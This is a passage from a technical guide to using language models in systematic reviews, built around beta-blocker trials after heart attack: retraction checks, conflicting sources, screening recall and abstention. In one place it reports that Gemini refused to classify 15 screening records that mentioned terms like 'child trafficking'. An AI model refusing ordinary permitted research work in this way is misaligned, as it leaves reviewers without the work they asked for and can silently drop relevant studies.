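The third step guards against false alarms. Portenoy (2024) acknowledged in *Retractions data update* that OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, had wrongly marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only corrections or expressions of concern. The reason for a retraction also matters. Among the retracted papers Gracia matched, 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, but 10% cited duplicate publication. If a journal retracts a paper because it repeats an earlier one, the trial itself may be sound, and the team needs to find the earlier report before it decides.

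Crossref warns that its coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete, so a search that finds neither is weaker evidence than one that finds no retraction. Agreement between databases doesn't add much either. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample, but it takes its retraction data from Retraction Watch, so it would probably miss any retractions that Retraction Watch misses.

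The team has to repeat the check for retractions throughout the review, because a journal can retract a trial at any point, and keep checking after publication. Xu and colleagues found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled retracted trials, and only 38.3% of them were published after the earliest retraction. The rest came out before any of those trials had been retracted, so a check before publication could not have caught the problem.

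### Running the analysis again

When a trial is removed from a review, the team should recalculate the pooled result without it. Suppose the beta-blocker review has pooled Trial A, Trial B and Trial C, the large new trial from the living-review example.

| Trial retracted | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| A (weight 100) | 0.95 | 0.89 to 1.02 |
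| B (weight 400) | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| C (weight 400) | 0.96 | 0.88 to 1.04 |

Excluding either A or C removes the evidence of a benefit, even though A has only a quarter of C's weight. Excluding B makes the drug look better.

Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses. This reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of them, changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0%, and changed the size of the effect by more than half in 15.7%. The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with ten studies as in those with 20 or more. Some of the changes in significance would have happened whichever trials were removed, because less data means a wider confidence interval, so the 16.0% isn't purely a measure of the harm done by bad trials.

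Smaller studies have had mixed results. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study in which removing the retracted data made no significant difference and another in which it altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses. Removing two publications from a meta-analysis of ivermectin for COVID-19 overturned its finding of fewer deaths. A team can't tell from these studies whether its own result will hold, but recalculating it without the retracted data takes minutes.

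### Reviews that already include a retracted trial

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a trial they used was retracted. Retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews that Xu and colleagues traced to 157 guideline documents.

Cochrane requires teams to list retracted studies as excluded. For published reviews, Cochrane's *Flowchart to determine impact of a study/studies with an associated retraction* covers whether the review included the study, whether other included studies have a retraction or expression of concern, and how much the study contributed. The review needs a new version if removing the study changes the conclusion; otherwise, a dated note with the recalculated result would probably be enough.

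Reviews that include retracted trials are a particular problem for language models because a retrieval system may supply the review instead of the trials behind it. Checking the review's own identifier shows no retraction, and the model can quote the review's conclusion accurately. A team that relies on an existing review should therefore check whether any of the trials it pooled have been retracted.

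### A score for retraction awareness

Chauhan proposes a score for systems that write about research:

R = 1 − (retracted citations used as support without a warning) / (citations that support a claim)

Suppose a model's summary of the beta-blocker evidence has ten citations that support claims. Two are to retracted trials, one with a warning and one without. Only the citation without a warning lowers R, so R = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If a summary has no citations that support claims, the denominator is set to 1.

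The score doesn't reflect how much each citation matters. R would be 0.9 whether the unflagged paper was Trial C, which the whole finding of fewer deaths depends on, or a paper supporting a passing remark. Adding ten sound citations would raise the score to 0.95, and a summary with no citations would score a perfect 1.

Inventing references also raises the score. If each answer in the stem-cell test counts as one supporting citation, ChatGPT scores about 0.7, Grok 0.6 and DeepSeek 0.99. DeepSeek would rank first even though it made up most of its sources, so the score should only be used after checking that the references exist.

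Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, and argues that the score is informative mainly on contested or fraud-prone topics. He also writes that the score can be computed from Retraction Watch and Crossref data. Those sources identify the retracted papers, but a person or a model must still read the text to decide whether each citation supports a claim and whether it has a warning. The score also does not account for retracted trials that enter through a review, or fabricated studies that no journal has retracted yet.

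## When sources disagree

Even after a team has removed the retracted trials, the sound ones can disagree. Of three large trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack, reported in 2024 and 2025, two found no benefit and the third found about 15% fewer of the bad outcomes it counted. Reviewers have to work out why the trials differ before they can advise doctors.

### Five kinds of disagreement

What a synthesis should do depends on what the sources disagree about.

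| Disagreement over | Beta-blocker example | What a good synthesis does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | A paper gives two different patient numbers for the same trial | Finds the right number and uses it |
| Time | Trials from the 1980s found a benefit, and most recent ones did not | States which period each result applies to |
| Populations or definitions | One trial enrolled patients with an ejection fraction of 45%, and another excluded them | Gives each group its own result, or applies one definition to all the trials |
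| Values | One guideline panel recommends the drug, and another says only that doctors should consider it | Reports both positions and the reasons for them |
| A document and the model's memory | The model learned that everyone takes beta-blockers after a heart attack, and a new trial found no benefit | Follows the document if it passes the other checks, and flags the clash |

Simple factual errors occur even in papers from leading journals. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) combined the patient records of five trials. The abstract of the accepted manuscript gives 2,277 patients for the Danish trial, but the results section gives 277. The five trials add up to the stated total of 17,801 only with 2,277, so a reader can find the correct figure by addition. A companion paper, *β blockers after myocardial infarction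 with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (Rossello, Prescott and colleagues, 2025), gives a total of 339 patients for a Japanese trial, although Kristensen and colleagues analysed 657 patients from it. The 339 is almost certainly wrong, but a reader would have to check the trial's own report to find the right number.

When two trials differ only by chance, the team should pool them rather than look for the one that is right.

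The guideline panels in the table are real. The European panel says doctors should consider beta-blockers for patients whose ejection fraction is above 40%, while the American panel recommends them. The panels may have interpreted the trials differently, but trials can't determine how large a benefit justifies taking a pill every day. If a model summarizes both positions as "guidelines recommend beta-blockers", it leaves out a choice that the doctor and patient should make.

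A model's memory isn't a source anyone can check, so it shouldn't override a document. A conflict between the two is still worth flagging because the document may be outdated or deliberately misleading.

### Three trials of beta-blockers

Each of the three trials randomly assigned patients to take a beta-blocker or not. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours the drug. Each trial's weight is 1/SE², with the SE calculated from its published confidence interval.

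| Trial | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Patients | Hazard ratio (95% CI) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REDUCE-AMI | 50% or more | Death or heart attack | About 5,000 | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) | 104 |
| REBOOT | Above 40% | Death, heart attack or admission for heart failure | 8,505 | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) | 154 |
| BETAMI–DANBLOCK | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, a procedure to reopen an artery, or a dangerous heart rhythm | 5,574 | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) | 215 |

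REDUCE-AMI ran mostly in Sweden and REBOOT in Spain and Italy. BETAMI in Norway and DANBLOCK in Denmark were separate trials with similar designs, and their investigators published them together.

BETAMI–DANBLOCK has the largest weight, even though REBOOT had almost 3,000 more patients, because precision depends mainly on the number of events. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) reports 394 events with beta-blockers and 454 without in BETAMI–DANBLOCK, a total of 848. REBOOT had 623 events, the sum of the 316 and 307 that HealthDay (2025) reported.

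The three trials disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One result was statistically significant and two were not, but all three confidence intervals include every hazard ratio from 0.89 to 0.98. A true 7% reduction in hazard, for example, would be compatible with each trial.

Meta-analysts measure the disagreement with two statistics:

Q = Σ Wᵢ × (Yᵢ − pooled effect)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

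Here k is the number of trials, and Wᵢ and Yᵢ are the weight and effect of trial i, as in the pooling formula. For hazard ratios, Yᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio. If the trials' results differed only by chance, Q would average k − 1. I² is the share of the variation between trials that chance doesn't explain, and reviewers set it to 0 if it comes out negative.

The pooled hazard ratio for the three trials is 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.02. Q is 3.8, compared with an expected 2, so I² is 47%. Chance alone would produce a Q at least this large about 15% of the time. The calculation is only an illustration, since the trials counted different outcomes, and three trials are too few to estimate I² well.

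A high I² doesn't necessarily mean that the trials differ by an amount that matters to patients. If the trials are very large, I² can be high even when their true effects are almost the same. Reviewers therefore also estimate the *between-trial variance*, which measures how much the true effects vary on the scale of the effect itself.

In GRADE, reviewers judge inconsistency by how much the estimates differ, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and what the heterogeneity statistics show. Reviewers lower the certainty by one level, for instance from high to moderate, if serious differences remain unexplained, and by two levels if those differences are very serious. If they find a credible explanation, such as a difference between patients, they can report each group separately without lowering the certainty.

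### How much heart function explains

The usual explanation for the beta-blocker results is that the drugs help patients with mildly reduced heart function but not those with normal function. Investigators from the trials pooled their patient records to test this in two analyses, which used the same outcome: death, heart attack or heart failure.

| | Ejection fraction 40% to 49% | Ejection fraction 50% or more |
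| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 4 | 5 |
| Patients | 1,885 | 17,801 |
| Events with and without beta-blockers | 106 and 129 | 717 and 748 |
| Hazard ratio (95% CI) | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |

Many cardiologists have accepted this split. Munkhaugen, Bakken and colleagues (2026) write in *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* that patients with normal function don't benefit unless they have another reason to take the drug, although some of them were investigators in BETAMI–DANBLOCK, the trial that found a benefit overall. Jernberg (2026) argues in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* that the guidelines should now change.

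Differences in heart function can't explain much of the gap between REBOOT and BETAMI–DANBLOCK, though. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a systematic review, suggests the gap arose partly because BETAMI–DANBLOCK enrolled a larger share of patients with mildly reduced function, but the shares were close, at 15% and 12%. These patients have events about 1.6 times as often as the others, so they supplied perhaps 22% of the events in BETAMI–DANBLOCK and 17% in REBOOT. If the true hazard ratios are 0.75 for these patients and 0.97 for the others, the overall hazard ratios would be about 0.92 in BETAMI–DANBLOCK and 0.93 in REBOOT. The observed hazard ratios were 0.85 in BETAMI–DANBLOCK and 1.04 in REBOOT.

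Something else must account for nearly all of the gap. The same review also notes that BETAMI–DANBLOCK's patients took other protective drugs less often, which may have left more events for beta-blockers to prevent. The trials counted different events, and chance may explain much of the gap. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence that heart function changes the drug's effect is suggestive. A test of the difference between 0.75 and 0.97 gives a p-value of about 0.07, so chance could still have produced the difference. A real difference is more plausible because Rossello and colleagues registered their analysis before the trial databases were locked, and because beta-blockers have an undisputed benefit in patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Rossello and colleagues also found no sign that the effect differed between trials (p = 0.95),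 but with only 235 events, that test could easily have missed a difference.

For patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, I² was 20% and the estimated between-trial variance was 0.005. With that variance, the true hazard ratios in most trials would lie between about 0.84 and 1.11. A reviewer would probably not lower the GRADE certainty for inconsistency. But the confidence interval for the variance extends to 0.104, which would allow true effects ranging from halving the risk to almost doubling it. Five trials therefore can't show that the effect is the same everywhere.

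Risk of bias must be judged separately. Patients and their doctors knew who was taking the drug, but the committees that confirmed heart attacks and heart failure did not, except in REDUCE-AMI. Between 11% and 18% of patients switched groups, which tends to make a drug look less effective than it is. Kristensen and colleagues already knew each trial's result when they wrote their analysis plan.

### What one trial would tell a clinician

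Suppose a doctor asks a retrieval system about two patients without heart failure, one with an ejection fraction of 45% and the other with 60%. The answer depends on which source the system retrieves.

| Source | Patient at 45% | Patient at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REDUCE-AMI | No answer | No benefit |
| REBOOT | No benefit | No benefit |
| BETAMI–DANBLOCK | Benefit | Benefit |
| Both pooled analyses | Probable benefit | No benefit found |

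A system that relied on REBOOT could lead the doctor to withhold a useful drug from the first patient. In the pooled analysis, similar patients had 43.0 events per 1,000 patient-years without beta-blockers and 32.6 with them, or roughly one fewer event for every 100 patients treated for a year. A system that relied on BETAMI–DANBLOCK could lead the doctor to prescribe a daily pill to the second patient, whose group had nearly the same event rate without the drug (24.5) as with it (23.7).

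Each of these answers could come with a real citation and an accurate quotation, so checks for invented references or unsupported claims would not catch the problem. REDUCE-AMI gives the right answer for the second patient, but even that trial becomes misleading if the system drops the entry criterion and applies the result to the first patient.

A good synthesis would report results for the two groups separately. It would state that there is no evidence that beta-blockers reduce deaths in patients with normal function, 335 of whom died with the drug and 326 without it. It would also limit its conclusion to patients with no other reason to take a beta-blocker. About half of the people screened for BETAMI and DANBLOCK were ineligible, mostly because they already needed a beta-blocker for another condition, such as an irregular heartbeat or uncontrolled high blood pressure.

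### Why counting papers fails

Counting the sources on each side of a disagreement is unreliable when several papers draw on the same patients. REBOOT's investigators have published the main results, a paper comparing women and men, and *Effect of beta blocker withholding or withdrawal after myocardial infarction* (2025), which examines whether stopping the drug has a different effect from never starting it. REBOOT also supplied 42% of the patients in one pooled analysis and 52% in the other. A search could easily return five papers that all depend on the same 8,505 people.

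Suppose a model finds the three REBOOT papers and the BETAMI–DANBLOCK paper, and takes REBOOT's overall result from each of the three. A vote goes three to one against beta-blockers, when there is really one data set on each side. Weighting by precision doesn't help if the model treats the papers as separate trials:

| How the model counts REBOOT | Pooled hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
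| Once | 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.02 |
| Three times | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.05 |

The mistake moves the estimate towards no effect and narrows the interval, so the wrong answer looks more certain than the right one. Reviews, news stories and guideline pages that repeat a trial's result further increase the number of sources without adding any patients.

A team can guard against double counting by giving each trial one identifier, usually its registration number, and linking every paper on the trial to it. Software can then count trials instead of papers. Each pooled analysis also needs a list of the trials it includes, so that the team doesn't add the REBOOT trial to an average that already contains it.

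### How models choose between two documents

*HealthContradict* tests what language models do when health documents contradict each other. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents on 81 questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. One document in each pair supported the answer the researchers took as correct, and the other contradicted it. The documents averaged 2,347 words, so they were much closer to real sources than the single lines in Ahmed and colleagues' test of outdated documents.

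Each model answered yes or no under five conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| Correct one only | 97.5 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 70.0 |
| Incorrect one only | 64.5 | 42.3 | 60.8 | 37.8 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5 | 83.3 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
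| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o lost 13 points when the same two documents came in the opposite order. A team can easily test for this by running the question again with the documents in reverse order. If the answer changes, the model isn't choosing between the documents consistently, and a person should read both.

Always answering "no" would have been correct in 73.5% of cases, a higher score than Llama-3.1-8B achieved in any condition that included a document. The drop in scores with an incorrect document overstates how readily the models accept false information, because they were prompted to answer from the supplied text.

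Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, did better than the original in all five conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training helps models use correct documents and resist incorrect ones. But in their results, when given only the incorrect document, Qwen2.5-7B got 54.7% right, while its medically trained version got 41.5%.

The yes-or-no format also gave the models no way to report a disagreement, even where the evidence was unclear. In the coffee question, for example, the document marked correct is about green coffee, and the scientific evidence for "yes" is a meta-analysis which found that caffeine "might" promote weight loss. A careful reviewer would treat that as a disagreement over definitions.

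*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on conflicts between text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short triples such as (REBOOT, took place in, Spain). Its benchmark, ConflictQA, has 802 questions that either source can answer alone and 430 that need both. To create the conflicts, the researchers used GPT-4o to write plausible wrong answers and put them into one of the sources. A review team could face a similar conflict between a trial register's entry and the published article.

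On the 802 simpler questions, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answers 87.3% of the time when the sources agreed. This fell to 51.9% when the text was wrong and 32.1% when the triples were wrong. Most of the other models also did worse with wrong triples than with wrong text, which suggests that they rely more on short, structured facts than on prose. Asking them to reason step by step could make them rely more on the text.

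Nothing in the two sources showed which was reliable, so the model could only use its memory to choose between them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless see these results as a failure to identify the reliable source. Choosing between the sources at random would score about 44% across the two conditions, and GPT-5.1 averaged 42%. The scoring also penalised models for reporting both answers, which didn't count as an exact match, although this would often have been the best response for a review.

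XoT, a proposed two-stage remedy, has the model list every candidate answer with its evidence and then choose one. On questions that needed both sources and had misleading triples, XoT improved GPT-4o's scores by a relative 20% over a prompt that warned about conflicts. The list is probably more useful to a review team than the final choice, because reviewers can use it to see what the sources disagree about.

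### Measuring hidden disagreement with ConflictScore

The support check for unsupported claims asks whether some source backs each claim. BETAMI–DANBLOCK is enough for "beta-blockers reduce bad outcomes" to pass, whatever REBOOT found. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, published a measure in June 2026 that looks for the opposing source as well. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
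2. It compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that backs only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. Software turns the labels into two scores.

Let D⁺ be the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it. A claim is *conflicted* if both are at least 1.

CS-C = conflicted claims / all claims

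CS-R = average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

CS-C measures how much of the answer is in dispute, and CS-R how heavily the documents lean against it. Lower is better for both.

Liu and colleagues give an example of an answer with six claims. Every claim has at least one supporting document, so the answer would score a perfect 1.0 on FActScore, an older measure. Four of the claims also have a contradicting document, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. CS-R is 0.38, an average that includes a 0 for each of the two undisputed claims. The four disputed claims therefore average about 0.57, which means that, on average, slightly more than half of the documents supporting or contradicting each one contradicted it.

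An answer can get a low CS-C score and still be wrong. CS-C doesn't count a claim as conflicted if every document contradicts it, because no document supports it, so an answer made up entirely of such claims would get a perfect score of 0. A team should therefore use CS-C only on claims that have already passed the support check.

CS-R also counts documents, so a data set counts again each time another paper reports it. If one REBOOT paper contradicts a claim and the BETAMI–DANBLOCK paper supports it, the claim's ratio is 1/2. Two more REBOOT papers that contradict the claim would raise the ratio to 3/4, even if they included no new patients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't account for how reliable each document is.

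### How well it detects conflict

To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents, from existing datasets. 1,280 of the claims are conflicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the claims it flagged were conflicted according to the benchmark's labels, for an F1 score of 0.94 (1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

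However, many of the items without conflicts were easy. In four of the benchmark's five parts, these items consisted of a claim, a document that supports it and two random documents on other topics. The fifth part uses real web pages on contested questions, which is closer to what a review team faces. Gemini still found 94% of the conflicts there, but it wrongly reported a conflict for 13 of the 79 claims without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 23 of them.

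Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors by hand:

| Cause | Errors (of 50) |
| --- | --- |
| The benchmark's own label was wrong or outdated | 28 |
| The document contained statements on both sides | 11 |
| The model drew the wrong inference | 6 |
| The model or label confused two things with the same or similar names | 5 |

More than half of the apparent errors were therefore errors in the labels, which suggests that the model was more accurate than its score. But nobody checked the cases where the model and the label agreed, and both may be wrong in some of them, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower than the score.

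Documents that contain statements for and against a claim may cause more trouble in medicine than they did here, because trial reports routinely describe earlier trials with different results. Kristensen and colleagues' paper found no benefit from beta-blockers in patients with normal heart function, but it also reports hazard ratios of 0.85 from BETAMI–DANBLOCK and 0.75 in patients with mildly reduced function. A model could label the paper as supporting or contradicting the same claim, depending on which paragraph it used. Using only a trial's own results section would reduce this risk.

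### Asking for balance

The easiest control is to tell the model to be balanced. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for three-paragraph reports. Some prompts didn't mention disagreement, some asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and some added detailed rules, such as attributing information and noting conflicts. The table gives CS-C for each.

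| Model | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

For GPT-5.4 Mini, the detailed rules removed about one conflicted claim in every hundred. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error, so even that reduction could be due to chance. The rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse.

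The score can miss a balanced report, so it doesn't show that asking for balance is useless. Someone who reads "REBOOT found no benefit, but BETAMI–DANBLOCK did" learns about the disagreement. But the software splits that sentence into two claims, and each may still count as conflicted. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the detailed rules didn't help more. Somebody would have to read the reports to find out whether they had become more balanced.

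Showing a model the conflicts in its own answer worked somewhat better. In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each model answered from ten web pages, received a list of detected conflicts and answered again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1.0 to 2.4 points for three other models. Part of the gain came from better instructions, since a prompt that asked for careful use of evidence, without the list, raised Gemini's accuracy to 86.8%. The revised answers also had the benefit of a second attempt.

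The second attempt sometimes made things worse. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the conflict check, it in effect counted sources and changed its answer, because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too.

In a review, it is safer to use these tools to find disagreements and let people resolve them. The model can fill in one row per trial with the registration number, entry criteria, outcome definition, result and confidence interval. Where the results differ, a reviewer identifies the kind of disagreement and decides whether to correct a number, pool the trials, split the patients into groups or report both results. The model then writes from the finished table, and software checks that every trial in it appears in the text. For the beta-blocker trials,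 the entry criteria column would show that REDUCE-AMI excluded patients with an ejection fraction of 45%, so its result can't be used to answer a question about one.

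## Missing context

A table of trials can reveal a disagreement only if it includes every relevant trial and every row is complete. Trials and details can be lost at any step from the search to the summary.

### Studies lost in screening

A model that screens titles and abstracts may discard thousands of records that nobody reads again. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the relevant records in each of five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a real review that used models for screening, Llama 3.3 kept 67.5% and Llama 4 Scout kept 80%. The reviewers considered both too unreliable to exclude studies on their own.

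Screening accuracy also depends on the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models on four reviews. Sensitivity averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The prompts that scored best on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of kept records that are relevant, had a sensitivity of only 72.2%. A team that chose its prompt by F1 would save about a third of the screening work but miss more than a quarter of the relevant studies.

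The most cautious recent method accepts a decision only when three models agree. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, describe it as follows:

1. People independently screen 10% to 20% of the records and settle their disagreements.
2. The team adjusts a prompt on those records with one model, then gives the final prompt to two models from other companies.
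3. If the models' unanimous decisions don't match the people's closely enough, the team goes back to screening by hand.
4. Otherwise, the models screen the remaining records. Software accepts the unanimous decisions, and people make the rest.

They tried this on their own review with GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all long since replaced. Of the 471 records people had already screened, the models agreed on 402 and wrongly discarded one of the 50 relevant ones. This probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the team had adjusted the prompt 22 times on the same records. The models then agreed on 1,647 new records and wrongly discarded one of 187 relevant ones, but a single research assistant decided which of these were relevant.

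Hilkenmeier and colleagues also applied the method to older data from other teams, with other sets of models. They suggest stopping if F1 is below 0.9 or if Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is below 0.8.

| Data | Records with full agreement | Sensitivity among them | F1 | Result of the stop rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bannach-Brown | 79% | 97% | 0.96 | Continue |
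| Meijboom | 57% | 100% | 0.78 | Stop |
| Menon | 61% | 85% | 0.92 | Continue |
| Measles | 82% | 88% | 0.91 | Continue |
| Own review, first 471 records | 85% | 98% | 0.95 | Continue |
| Own review, 2,499 records | 82% | 99% | 0.91 | Continue |

The rule would have stopped the only review in which the models missed no relevant records and allowed the two in which they missed the most. Some of this could be chance, since the Meijboom and Menon sets each had only about 25 relevant records with full agreement, but in the measles data the models missed roughly 60. F1 penalises a wrongly kept record as much as a wrongly discarded one, so the stop rule should use sensitivity instead.

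The method saves less work than Hilkenmeier and colleagues claim. They report a reduction of over 70%, but they count only two readers for the first 471 records, which three people read. Counting the third reader lowers the reduction to about 62%.

Gemini also refused to classify 15 records that contained terms such as "child trafficking". Those records went to human reviewers, but software that treated a refusal as "irrelevant" would have excluded them.

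### Checking a sample of the discarded records

A team can have people read a random sample of the discarded records to estimate how many relevant studies it discarded. Suppose a review has found 60 relevant studies and discarded 5,000 records. The reviewers check 300 of the discarded records and find nothing relevant.

By a common rule of thumb, if a random sample of n records contains no relevant ones, the team can be 95% confident that at most 3/n of the records it was drawn from are relevant. Here that is 3/300, or 1%, so the 5,000 records may include up to about 50 relevant studies. Recall could therefore be as low as 60/(60 + 50), or 55%. The number missing is probably much smaller, but this sample can't rule out 50.

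For larger samples, the team should account for the share of the pile it has already read. If M relevant records are in the pile and the team reads a share f of it, then

chance of finding none ≈ (1 − f)^M

The largest M that still gives a chance of at least 5% is the most that may be missing.

| Discarded records checked, none relevant | Most that may be missing | Lowest recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
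| 300 | About 50 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 82% |
| About 2,600 | 3 | 95% |

To show 95% recall, the team would have to read more than half of the pile. If the sample of 300 contained just one relevant record, the best estimate for the whole pile would be about 17 relevant records, with an upper limit of almost 80.

Reviewers can find more of the lost studies by first reading the records most likely to have been wrongly excluded, such as those without an abstract or those that one of the models marked for inclusion. They still need to check a random sample of the remaining records and should report those results separately, because errors found in the riskiest records are a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere.

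A percentage also needs a stated denominator. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a proposed guideline for AI-assisted reviews, cites a policy review in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The estimated "false-exclusion rate" was zero, with an upper limit of 5%, but *ARISMA* doesn't define the rate. If it is the share of relevant articles that GPT-4 excluded, the result is excellent. If it is the share of excluded articles that were relevant, GPT-4 could have wrongly excluded about 2,000 relevant articles, more than the 1,738 articles it kept.

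Sampling the discarded records can't reveal studies that the search never retrieved. For those, Moghaddam and Alipour recommend listing studies that the search must find and treating the search as a failure if it misses any. Finding all of 20 known trials shows only that the search finds at least 86% of such trials. Showing that it finds at least 95% would require finding all of 59. The trials that experts can name are also usually the easiest to find, so passing the test can overstate how well the search finds the others.

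### Unpublished trials and unreported outcomes

Even a perfect search of journals misses trials that no journal published. Researchers and journals have less reason to publish a trial that found no benefit from a drug, so publication bias favours the drug.

One unpublished trial can change a conclusion. The three imaginary beta-blocker trials, A, B and C, gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.87 to 0.99. Suppose a fourth trial, as large as Trial A, found a risk ratio of 1.10 and nobody published it. Including it would move the pooled ratio to 0.95 and the interval to 0.89 to 1.01. Because that interval includes 1, the trials would no longer show a clear benefit.

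A journal article may also omit some of the outcomes a trial measured. If the investigators measured deaths and repeat heart attacks but reported only the heart attacks, the review's pooled result for deaths leaves out the trial's patients. A model that reads only the article can't tell that the trial measured deaths.

Trial registries, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, are the main control for both problems because investigators are supposed to enter a trial and its planned outcomes before they enrol patients. A review team can use them in five steps:

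1. Search the registries for the drug and the condition, and include trials with no linked publication.
2. Match each entry to the papers already found, using its registration number.
3. For a completed trial without a paper, look for results in the registry and in regulators' documents, then ask the investigators.
4. Compare the planned outcomes with those in the paper, and check the entry's history for changes made after the trial began.
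5. Report how many trials and patients are still missing, and calculate what results they would need to have to change the conclusion.

Recording a missing outcome as "no effect" would be a mistake, because nobody outside the trial knows the result. Registries also have gaps, especially for trials from the 1980s, most of which predate them.

Language models don't remove this bias by reading more papers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that models may not detect or correct such bias, whereas experts learn to adjust for it when they combine studies.

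### When the model receives only part of the text

A model may receive an abstract instead of the full paper, or a PDF conversion that has lost its tables. If the abstract reports only repeat heart attacks and the question is about deaths, the model's output should state that the text doesn't answer the question. The team can then get the rest of the paper.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google, formally defines this test. A text is *sufficient* for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a fraudulent trial report can be sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory texts are insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult cases.

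Joren and colleagues found that supplying documents made models less likely to *abstain*, or decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the drop was appropriate because many of the documents contained the answer, but the models also often answered wrongly when the documents were insufficient.

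"Sufficient Context" advises against abstaining every time the text is insufficient, because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly from memory. Its method combines a label for whether the text is sufficient with the model's confidence, and abstains below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. A review team should be stricter and make the model abstain whenever the text is insufficient, since an answer from memory has no source that anyone can check.

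Telling a model to abstain may not stop it from answering without enough evidence. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 small and medium-sized open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some also refused many questions they could have answered.

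*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports much better results from a similar instruction. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on three-part questions, with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without the instruction, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts, respectively. Adding a sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to say what it didn't cover reduced the rates to 0% and 6%.

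The difference probably comes from how the tests presented the gaps. Many of Chen and colleagues' passages named the right people and events but lacked one necessary fact, and the model had to choose between a short answer and "unanswerable". Mohammadi's models could answer one part and decline another. His test also had only 30 cases, which he wrote himself. An abstract of the right trial is more like Chen and colleagues' passages, so a team shouldn't rely on the instruction alone. *CLADE* (2026) reports that accurate but overly general passages can stop models from abstaining.

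Chen and colleagues check sufficiency before the model writes anything. Their tool, RINSE, adds up three scores:

- whether the passages cover every part of the question
- whether any passage offers an answer
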